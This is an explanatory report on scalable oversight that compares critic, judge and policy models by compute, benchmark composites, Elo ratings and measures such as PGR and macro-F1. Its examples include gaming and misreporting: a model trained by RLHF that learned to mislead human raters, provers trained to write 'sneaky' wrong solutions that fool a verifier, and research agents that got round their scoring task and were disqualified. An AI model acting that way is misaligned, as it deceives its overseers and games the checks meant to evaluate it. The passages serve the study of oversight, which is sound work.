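# What "weaker" and "stronger" mean when a critic model is compared with a policy model

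## What critics and policies are, and which strengths can be compared

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how people can keep checking the work of AI systems that come to outperform them. Many of its methods use one model to check another. A *policy* is the model whose answers need checking, such as code, proofs or summaries. A *critic* is a model that reads the policy's answer and points out faults in it. A *judge*, which may be a person or a model, gives the final verdict on the answer, with or without the critic's help. *Overseer* refers to the critic and the judge together, or to whichever of them does the checking.

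Papers in this field regularly describe the overseer as "weaker" than the policy. The word matters because the experiments are meant to prepare for a time when policies are more capable than their human overseers, and a success with a weak overseer seems to apply to that case. But researchers measure weakness in several ways, and a model can be weaker than another on one measure and equal to it on a different one.

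The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, a language model's policy is a probability distribution over possible answers. It is written π_θ(y | x), the probability that a model with parameters θ responds to the prompt x with the text y. Training adjusts θ so that answers with high rewards become more probable. In the cases relevant to this report, the reward comes from a judge.

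### A coding model, its reviewer and its rater

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes such an arrangement at OpenAI. In one example, a user wants a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT, the policy, writes code that checks whether the file's path starts with that name. The critic, CriticGPT, quotes the line and objects that a user could get around it with a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) or with a similarly named directory, such as "/safedir2", which starts with the same letters. The judge is a paid contractor, typically with about five years of Python experience, who rates the code.

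In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training assistants, developers first train a reward model to predict the contractors' ratings. An algorithm then adjusts the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly. McAleese and colleagues did not go on to retrain ChatGPT, because it would have cost too much. They assumed that contractors who catch more bugs would produce better training data.

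Relative strength matters because of the training loop. If a contractor overlooks the flaw in the path check and rates the function as good, the reward model learns that functions of this kind score well, and the policy writes more of them. Training doesn't penalize the policy for faults that no rater can see, and it rewards faults that make the code look cleaner. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that after a model was trained this way, human raters approved more of its wrong answers, although it had barely improved at the tasks. The critic's job is to point out the fault before the rater scores the code. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) had already shown that this is possible for summaries.

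A critic can only help a contractor judge a model's output if it finds faults the contractor would have missed. CriticGPT caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than contractors who spent around fifty minutes on each example. But it also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than they did, and contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer of these false reports than CriticGPT alone. So the critic was stronger than the contractors at finding bugs but weaker at avoiding false reports. Contractors had designed the inserted bugs to be subtle, so the margin may be different for mistakes a model makes naturally.

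The critic is harder to compare with the policy. OpenAI initialised CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training) and fine-tuned CriticGPT with less computing power. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Codex, OpenAI's later coding product, the same underlying model writes and reviews code. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) a day. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. This critic is useful even though it has the same size and general ability as the policy.

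### Three comparisons behind one word

"Weaker" can mean that the critic is weaker than the policy, that the judge is weaker than the policy, or that the judge is weaker than the critic. An experiment can specify any one of these differences in strength and leave the others unspecified.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the strength of the critic with that of the policy. One of its tests used 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The critic, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, had a *solve rate* (the share of tasks a model gets right when it answers alone) of 40%. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, had a solve rate of 71.7%, and it reached 75% when it revised its answers after reading the critiques. That is a gain of two problems, and some of it may come from having a second attempt,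 because the AIME test had no condition in which the policy revised without a critique. The set-up also has no judge, since the policy itself decides what to do with the criticism, so the test doesn't measure whether a weak critic would help someone else grade the answers.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compare the judge's strength with the policy's in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. The judge had the lower solve rate in every pair, sometimes by a wide margin. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The stronger model in each pair served as both policy and critic. They compared consultancy, in which the judge hears only the policy's defence of its answer, with a form of debate in which the judge also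 hears an independent critic.

Two of their pairs show that the gap in ability between policy and judge does little to predict how much a critic helps. Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% of the programming problems and its judge, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65.2%, a gap of 8.5 percentage points. The gap was almost the same, 8.7 points, for OpenAI's downloadable models: gpt-oss-120B solved 67.7% and its judge, gpt-oss-20B, solved 59.0%. Adding the critic improved the Qwen judge's verdicts by 7 to 14 points, depending on the prompt, but had no measurable effect on the gpt-oss judge's verdicts.

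The pairs were separated by the *critic-judge gap*, which is how much better the critic is than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The Qwen critic was clearly better than its judge, while the gpt-oss critic was, if anything, slightly worse than its judge. This gap tracked the results, whereas the difference in solve rate did not. But there were only five pairs, and the split can't be attributed to the gap alone, because the gpt-oss judge also largely stopped checking answers for itself once it was given a critique. Its rate of independent verification fell from 67–82% to 16–31%.

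A critic's larger lead over the judge has drawbacks as well as benefits, at least when the judge is a person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, warns that helping human raters improve on AI raters becomes difficult once the AI raters are ahead. A judge who is much weaker than the critic can learn a lot from it but has little ability to notice when it is wrong.

### Sandwiching, and the model in the person's place

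The practice of testing oversight with a deliberately weak party goes back to a proposal called *sandwiching*. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) suggested choosing tasks on which a model's knowledge falls between that of two groups of people. The less capable group works with the model and tries to reach the judgements that the more capable group would make. In Cotra's running example, people without medical training try to get the best health advice that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, could give, and doctors look at the result only afterwards. The experts must stay out of the training because the method is practice for a future in which no expert knows more than the model.

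*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a first test with two simplifications. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Five people answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Another five answered 100 questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. With the model's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

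The people answering exam questions lacked knowledge, whereas the readers lacked only time, since an educated adult who had read the whole story could answer the questions about it. A commenter on Cotra's post had suggested this kind of shortcut, giving too little time or too few facts to people who could otherwise do the task. It is convenient, but a method that makes up for missing time may not make up for missing knowledge.

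One person in each group also turned out not to be weak. Working alone, the one in the exam group scored 84%, against 57% for the rest of the group, and the one in the story group scored 89%, against 49%. Both beat the model's best result, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of the analysis. The design calls for excluding them, though this leaves four people per task. "Non-expert" was therefore a claim about participants' scores that the researchers had to check, and it was false for two of the ten.

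Many later experiments use a weaker model in place of the person. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used less capable language models as judges to save money and time. Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were among the models that judged arguments by the more capable Gemini Pro 1.5 on nine tasks. The study made roughly five million model calls, more than a study with human judges could manage. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) made a similar substitution in training, using labels from small models instead of human labels. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still defines the weak party as a human user who cannot fully specify what they want from a piece of software or reliably check what they get.

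There is evidence that people and smaller models are weak in different ways, contrary to what replacing a person with a smaller model assumes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave 3,957 safety-related questions to 416 human raters and to AI models. Panels of three raters were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%, but they often failed on different questions. The panels were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. The errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for those of Sonnet and Gemini. A model judge with the same average score as a person may therefore share more of the policy's blind spots than the person would, and experiments with model judges could underestimate what a human adds.

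Help from a model seems to reduce that difference. On questions Sonnet got wrong, unaided panels were right 36.7% of the time, and panels that saw a shortlist of its candidate answers were right 20.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not establish cause. Overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7% with the shortlist), so the drop would not have been visible in an average.

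### How to score a verdict

A solve rate measures how well a model answers questions. An overseer needs other measures because it can make two kinds of error. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong answers that it flags as wrong. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that it flags as wrong. The terms used in the literature can be misleading. Elasky and colleagues and Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the judge approves, which is a missed detection. Code review researchers tend to call the detection rate "recall" and pair it with "precision", the share of flags that are justified.

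Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide both kinds of error. Suppose a policy gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and the judge approves every one. The judge is 80% accurate and has detected nothing. *Macro-F1* exposes this by scoring the two kinds of answer separately and averaging the results. For each kind,

F1 = 2 × (answers the judge correctly puts in this class) ÷ (answers the judge puts in this class + answers that belong in it).

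For right answers that gives 2 × 80 ÷ (100 + 80), or 0.89. For wrong answers it gives 2 × 0 ÷ (0 + 20), which is 0. The macro-F1 is the mean of the two, about 0.44. A more discriminating judge could have exactly the same accuracy:

| Judge | Wrong answers flagged (of 20) | Right answers flagged (of 80) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0.44 |
| Flags selectively | 15 | 15 | 80% | 0.73 |

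Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy inclines judges to agree with whatever the policy proposes. Macro-F1 reduces the effect of the mix of right and wrong answers but does not remove it. If half the answers were wrong and the selective judge kept the same detection and false alarm rates, its macro-F1 would rise from 0.73 to 0.78. Comparing scores across policies with very different solve rates therefore requires some care.

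Nor does macro-F1 reveal which error an overseer makes, and the two do different damage. Elasky and colleagues consider approval of wrong answers the graver fault in training, because it teaches the policy that flawed reasoning pays, while a false alarm merely withholds a reward. Trębacz and colleagues likewise accept over-sensitive checkers in training, though they warn that a policy which learns to please its checker may become overcautious or stylised. For a reviewer that serves working programmers they reverse the priority. A comment is worth making, on their account, when the following quantity is high:

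P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

An overseer that catches 90% of faults but raises many false alarms can be the stronger one in training and the weaker one when a programmer uses it.

Researchers compare the strength of critics and policies in five main ways. The first is by size, measured by parameter count, training compute or training loss (a model's prediction error in training). The second is by general capability, measured by broad benchmarks and ratings. The third is by skill at the particular task, whether solving it or checking it. The fourth is by what each has to work with, so two copies of one model can differ in strength if only one has the source text, the tools or the time to think. The fifth is by kind of task and kind of error, on the view that no single number is enough.

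## The gap as a difference in size, compute or training loss

The simplest way to get a weak overseer is to use a small model. Developers train families of models that share an architecture and training data and differ mainly in scale, so an experimenter can use a small model from a family as the judge and a large one as the policy.

One advantage of defining the gap by scale is that the experimenter knows it before the experiment begins, whereas a solve rate comes from a test and depends on its questions. Scale can also vary by factors of thousands or millions, while a solve rate stops at 100%, so researchers can plot how oversight changes as the gap widens. And because the small and large models learned from the same text in the same way, a difference in their behaviour probably comes from scale. If the models came from two different companies, the difference could also come from their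 training data or methods.

Researchers still use parameter count as shorthand for strength. In another part of their 2026 study, Jin and colleagues trained policies on critiques from weak critics, where "weak" meant smaller than the policy. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters criticised one with 4 billion, and Phi-4-mini criticised a 14-billion-parameter Phi model.

### Parameters, operations and prediction error

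Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Their count, N, largely determines how much memory the model needs and how much work it does for each token (a word or fragment of a word). It says nothing about how much text the model learned from. Training compute takes that into account:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where D is the number of training tokens and C the number of arithmetic operations. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls this the common approximation. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

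Parameter count and compute can rank two models in opposite orders. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Training one with 70 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens took 4.2 × 10²³. The second model has almost nine times as many parameters, but the first used 1.7 times as much compute.

Three well-known models from the early 2020s show that this matters in practice. The parameter, token and compute figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022):

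| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 19 | 5.63 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5 | 5.54 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 1.2 | 5.46 × 10²³ |

Gopher is four times the size of Chinchilla and was trained with almost the same compute, but Chinchilla is the better model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) predicted that Gopher's compute budget would have been better spent on a model a quarter of the size with four times the text, and tested this by training Chinchilla. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio only minimises loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a small model on far more text,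 like the 8-billion-parameter example with 1,875 tokens per parameter, because a small model costs less to run.

Training loss measures how well a language model has learned to predict the next token. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 nats per token (the unit for natural logarithms) means that this probability was typically e⁻², or about 14%. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that loss falls as a power of model size, data or compute when the other factors do not limit it. For data the exponent is 0.095, so doubling the text lowers the loss by about 6%.

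Loss can therefore provide a common scale for models when size does not, as in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), where five models had different pretraining data. The models still need a common test, because loss per token depends on the text and on how each model divides it into tokens. Two companies' figures for their own training runs are thus not comparable.

### Seven orders of magnitude

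*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, used pretraining compute to compare models from the GPT-4 family that had not been trained as assistants. Their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

For each task, they first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then fine-tuned a large model on those labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. The small model takes the place of the judge and the large model learns from its labels, with no critic involved.

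The result is usually given as *performance gap recovered* (PGR). *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), one of several later studies to adopt the design, writes it as

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak).

"Weak" is the small model's score, "weak-to-strong" is the large model's score after training on the small model's labels, and "strong ceiling" is the large model's score after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small model, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it did when trained on correct labels.

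Burns and colleagues found positive PGRs almost everywhere, but the pattern depended on the task:

- On 22 sets of yes/no language questions, even very weak supervisors led to a PGR above 20%, and the largest students often passed 50%. For a given supervisor, PGR rose as the student grew.
- On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the gap was small. For a given supervisor, it fell as the student grew.
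- On predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred, PGR was usually about 10%. It almost never passed 20%, even when the models were fairly close in compute.

PGR depended a good deal on the training method. For the widest gap on the language tasks, the median rose from about 25% to nearly 80% when the loss function included an extra term that encouraged the student to keep its own confident predictions where they differed from the supervisor's labels. When the gap was small, the term helped little or did some harm. Passing the labels up through two models of intermediate size helped on chess, but it helped little on language tasks and not at all on preferences.

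Widening the compute gap therefore helped on one kind of task and hurt on another. If we know only that an overseer is four orders of magnitude weaker than its policy in compute, we can predict little without knowing the task. Showing this required a series of models that differed mainly in compute, which supports using compute as an experimental control but not as a summary of ability.

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the study, also tried to place people on the compute scale. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he described the models his team hoped to align as less than four orders of magnitude above human level, and superintelligence as more than ten. The unit was "effective" pretraining compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computation. Leike called compute a "pretty imperfect proxy" for capability and the figure of four an educated guess. He also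 reported that, in OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, the level at which contractors could write answers and the level at which they could evaluate them were two to three orders of magnitude apart. A person's position on this scale therefore depends on whether they are writing answers or evaluating them.

### Why PGR becomes unstable

Burns and colleagues paired models by compute, but PGR divides the stronger model's gain by a gap in task scores, so a larger gain can give a lower PGR. In a side experiment on image recognition, they used AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two stronger models. One reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. The other reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 42%.

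A small denominator causes more trouble. Suppose two experiments both report a PGR of 50%, and the middle score in each could be off by one percentage point:

| Weak | Weak-to-strong | Strong ceiling | PGR | PGR with a one-point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 80 | 50% | 45% or 55% |
| 60 | 61.5 | 63 | 50% | 17% or 83% |

The error in PGR is the error in the score divided by the gap. Errors in the other two scores add to it. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), an uncertainty of 0.9 points in accuracy became 4.2 points in PGR, even though the gap was fairly large, at about 21 points.

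Performance gap recovered (PGR) can fail as a measure when the two models are closely matched. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) used Mistral-7B as the weak model and Llama3-8B as the strong one. Although Llama3-8B has more parameters, the weak model beat the strong ceiling on two of four tests, for example by 89.4% to 86.5% on ethics questions, which made PGR invalid. On a set of maths word problems, the scores were 11.6% and 12.6%, so a one-point error in the trained model's score would move PGR by 100 percentage points.

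Some researchers have therefore gone back to plain scores. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports accuracy because the differences in PGR between weak models were not informative. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models, reports the distance from the strong ceiling in points. On unfamiliar data, its best method scored 5.45 points below that ceiling. Weak supervision accounted for only 0.23 of those points, and the change of data accounted for the rest. A PGR calculated against the same ceiling would have combined the two effects.

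### PGR as a target

In April 2026, researchers working with Anthropic put PGR to a new use, scoring automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the task of finding better ways to train a strong model with a weak one. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a test of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

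The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong one Qwen3-4B-Base. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose this pair partly because the large performance gap between them protects PGR from the instability above. The strong model has eight times as many parameters, but it is also two generations newer, and only the weak model had been trained for chat.

The best method carried over well to mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, but less well to coding, with a PGR of 0.47. Another of the agents' leading methods gained only half a point on Claude Sonnet 4, which is within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect they had not elicited Sonnet 4's knowledge, since they tried only one simple way of eliciting its preferences. In any case, a near-perfect PGR on one pair of models is weak evidence about the PGR on another pair.

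The agents also found ways around the task. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct and had the strong model ignore the teacher and pick that answer. Another ran code against tests to find out whether it worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. PGR could not have exposed them, because it is calculated from three scores, which don't show where the improvement came from.

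### How small a judge can be

Some of the most useful evidence for the compute view comes from training a policy against a smaller judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a policy to write solutions to grade-school maths problems that others could check. The judge, or verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The policy, or prover, then learns to write correct solutions that convince the judge and, when prompted to be "sneaky", incorrect ones that fool it. The judge in the next round also trains on these solutions.

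Kirchner and colleagues set the judge's size as a fraction of the policy's pretraining compute. Training went similarly for judges with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of that compute. With a ten-thousandth, it became unstable and produced weak policies whose solutions were hard to follow. With equal compute, the policy did well at maths, but its solutions were again hard to follow and the judge did not become harder to fool. They suspect that a policy can more easily predict the mistakes of a judge that closely resembles it, though they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

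Within the workable range, larger judges were more robust. After the initial round, none of the attacks beat a judge with a hundredth of the policy's compute within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three kinds of attack still beat a judge with a thousandth of the policy's compute until round four. These results give experimenters a range to aim for, at least for one model family and one kind of problem.

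### When size is unknown or misleading

People outside the leading companies often cannot calculate these ratios, because the companies rarely publish the size or compute of their best models. Burns and colleagues gave their model sizes only as fractions of GPT-4's compute, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Elasky and colleagues paired Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, but nobody outside Google can say how many times more parameters Pro has than Flash.

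Even a published parameter count can be ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If such a policy has 120 billion parameters and uses 5 billion per token, a conventional judge that uses all of its 20 billion is six times smaller by total count but four times larger by parameters used per token. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) proposes an "effective parameter count", the size of the conventional model that would reach the same loss. This makes the two models comparable, but it infers size from performance. The published values also hold only for models trained on 130 billion tokens, a small amount by later standards.

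A small model trained by distillation, which means learning from the outputs of a larger model, benefits from computation that its own parameter count and training run do not include. The effect of distillation is hard to isolate, but small models do catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A judge that looks weak because it is small may therefore match a frontier policy from the year before.

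Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant or a specialist, changes a model's skill but not its size. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint and developed different abilities. PGR also depends on this, since the strong model has the same parameters and pretraining whether it learns from weak labels or correct ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improvements are equivalent to a threefold gain in efficiency each year, on top of gains in pretraining.

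Those pretraining gains make it hard to compare models of different ages. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), the compute needed for a given capability falls by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a newer model could match one two years older with anywhere from 1/9 to 1/3,600 of its compute. The gains also differ between large and small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 came from the move to the transformer architecture and from the better balance of parameters and text that Chinchilla introduced, both of which help more at larger scale. A correction estimated on frontier models would therefore overstate a small judge's strength.

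Prices are public, but they are an unreliable substitute for size because they measure the cost of using a model, not the compute that went into training it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

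*The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes such falls to a mixture of economics, hardware and algorithms, so a cheaper model need not be a smaller one. The rate also depends on what is measured. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that prices across the whole market, adjusted for quality, roughly halved in a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. A judge with a low price per token may thus be a small model that thinks at length, and it may cost no less per verdict than a larger model.

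## The gap as a difference in general capability

Developers often keep a model's size secret, but they publish its test results, and outsiders can run their own tests. Researchers can therefore define the gap by a broad measure of capability, such as a score built from many benchmarks or a rating based on public votes. Carro and colleagues (2026) chose their judges from a leaderboard because they wanted a broad notion of capability.

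The case for a broad measure is that oversight experiments are meant to prepare for a future policy that outperforms its overseers, probably in many ways at once. It may know facts they don't, follow longer arguments than they can, and be more persuasive, so that its wrong answers are easier to believe as well as harder to refute. An experiment in which the judge lags only at competition mathematics reproduces little of this. A judge with a much lower general score probably lags in most of these respects, which makes it a better stand-in for the people who will oversee such a policy.

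This argument depends on abilities tending to rise together. If a model's skill at coding were unrelated to its skill at reading, an average of the two would be a poor measure of either.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) examined 77 models from 21 families, none trained as assistants. They collected scores on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

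The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three captured about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmark scores, so Ruan and colleagues interpreted it as general capability. Within each model family, it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but some families gained more capability than others from the same compute. This is a reason to prefer a capability score to a compute ratio when the judge and the policy come from different developers.

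Later studies with other models and tests also found a large common factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

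Some of this agreement comes from comparing very unequal models. A model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank the same way on almost any test, as Epoch AI points out. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured part of this effect with 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns controlled for parameter count. A general score is therefore most informative when the judge and the policy differ widely in capability, while their particular strengths matter more when they are close.

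The common factor may also be getting weaker. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the factor's share of the variation on four benchmarks peaked at 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It was 64% for models released from September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. But the later group contains only four models, too few to confirm a change.

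Epoch AI's own data support the same conclusion. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the general component captures only about half the variation across benchmarks created since 2023. A smaller second component, of borderline statistical significance, separates models that are good at working as agents from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on this second component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

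Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability drives performance on all the tests. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. The two look much the same in benchmark data but have different consequences for oversight. Almost all of these benchmarks score the answers a model produces, not its ability to find faults in another model's answers. If the deep explanation is right, a model with a higher general score should also be better at finding faults, whereas if the contingent one is right, it will be better only if its developers have also trained it for that.

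### Putting models on one scale

Averaging benchmark scores is difficult because few models have taken the same tests, and some tests are much harder than others. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, addresses this by linking benchmarks through the models they have in common. If many models have taken both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. Two models can then be placed on the same scale even if they have no test in common.

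Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

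The same gap on this scale can correspond to quite different gaps in solve rate. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, the predecessor of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. For a judge at 140 and a policy at 150, the formula gives:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's expected score | 39% | 25% |
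| Policy's expected score | 59% | 72% |
| Difference | 20 points | 47 points |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and checked it against the length of task that a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The method does not use this measure. The combined score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, while the median single benchmark explained 62%. This is good evidence that a composite predicts performance beyond its own tests, at least for other tasks that a model carries out itself.

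Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures a model's capabilities. Claude models, for example, did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their general score predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI but be very capable in its own field. A critic trained only to find bugs could therefore have a much lower ECI than the policy whose code it reviews and still find bugs that a higher-scoring model would miss.

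The size of a gap is less certain than the order of the models. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so in theory a step from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. If Lewis is right, two experiments that each have a ten-point gap may not be equally hard tests of oversight.

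### Separate ratings for overseeing and being overseen

A composite score shows how far apart two models are, but not how often the weaker one can successfully oversee the stronger. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by having 14 models play games in which a "Guard" oversees and a "Houdini" tries to defeat the oversight. For general capability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on models' answers.

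These are Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Only differences between ratings have a meaning, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. In each oversight game, Engels and colleagues gave every model two further Elo ratings, one for each role, because a model that is good at overseeing may be poor at defeating oversight. They chose the ratings that best fitted the win rates between all pairs of models, using the standard formula:

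P(overseer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) ÷ 400)).

E_G is the overseer's rating in its role and E_H is the overseen model's rating in the opposite role.

Next they modelled how a task rating depends on general Elo. They proposed a line with a flat stretch at each end:

- Below some threshold, a model can't play the game properly, and small improvements in general capability make no difference. Its task rating stays on a lower plateau.
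- Between this threshold and a higher one, the task rating rises in a straight line. With a slope of 0.5, for example, 100 extra points of general Elo add 50 points to the task rating.
- Above the higher threshold, there is nothing left to gain. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses will always draw, even if one is far more intelligent. The task rating stays on an upper plateau.

All three stages appeared in a simple test game, in which players take turns adding one to four to a running total and whoever reaches 21 wins. The weakest models played badly, the middle group improved with general Elo, and the strongest had found the winning strategy. The oversight games did not always show the full pattern, so Engels and colleagues used a statistical test to decide whether fitting the data required a plateau.

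### What a gap of 400 points implies

Suppose the policy has 400 more points of general Elo than the overseer. The overseer's chance of winning depends on how much of that gap carries over to the task:

| How the general gap carries over | Task gap | Overseer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Fully: both roles have a slope of 1 and neither has a head start | 400 | 9.1% |
| By half: both roles have a slope of 0.5 and neither has a head start | 200 | 24% |
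| Not at all: the two task ratings are equal | 0 | 50% |
| Fully, but the game gives the overseer a head start of 600 points | −200 | 76% |

The first figure is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), since a gap of 400 points makes the exponent 1. So a general gap of 400 is compatible with almost any result until we know the game.

If the two roles have different slopes, the overseer's chances depend on the pair's general level as well as on the gap. If the slope is 1 for the overseer and 0.5 for the overseen model, and both gain 200 points of general Elo, the overseer's task rating rises by 200 and the overseen model's by only 100. The overseer's chances improve although the general gap is still 400. With the slopes reversed, its chances would get worse.

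Once both models have reached their upper plateaus, a wider general gap has no effect on who wins. The contest may still be uneven, because one role may have a higher plateau than the other. In the counting game, for example, the player who moves first keeps an advantage however good both players are.

### Four games and a chain of overseers

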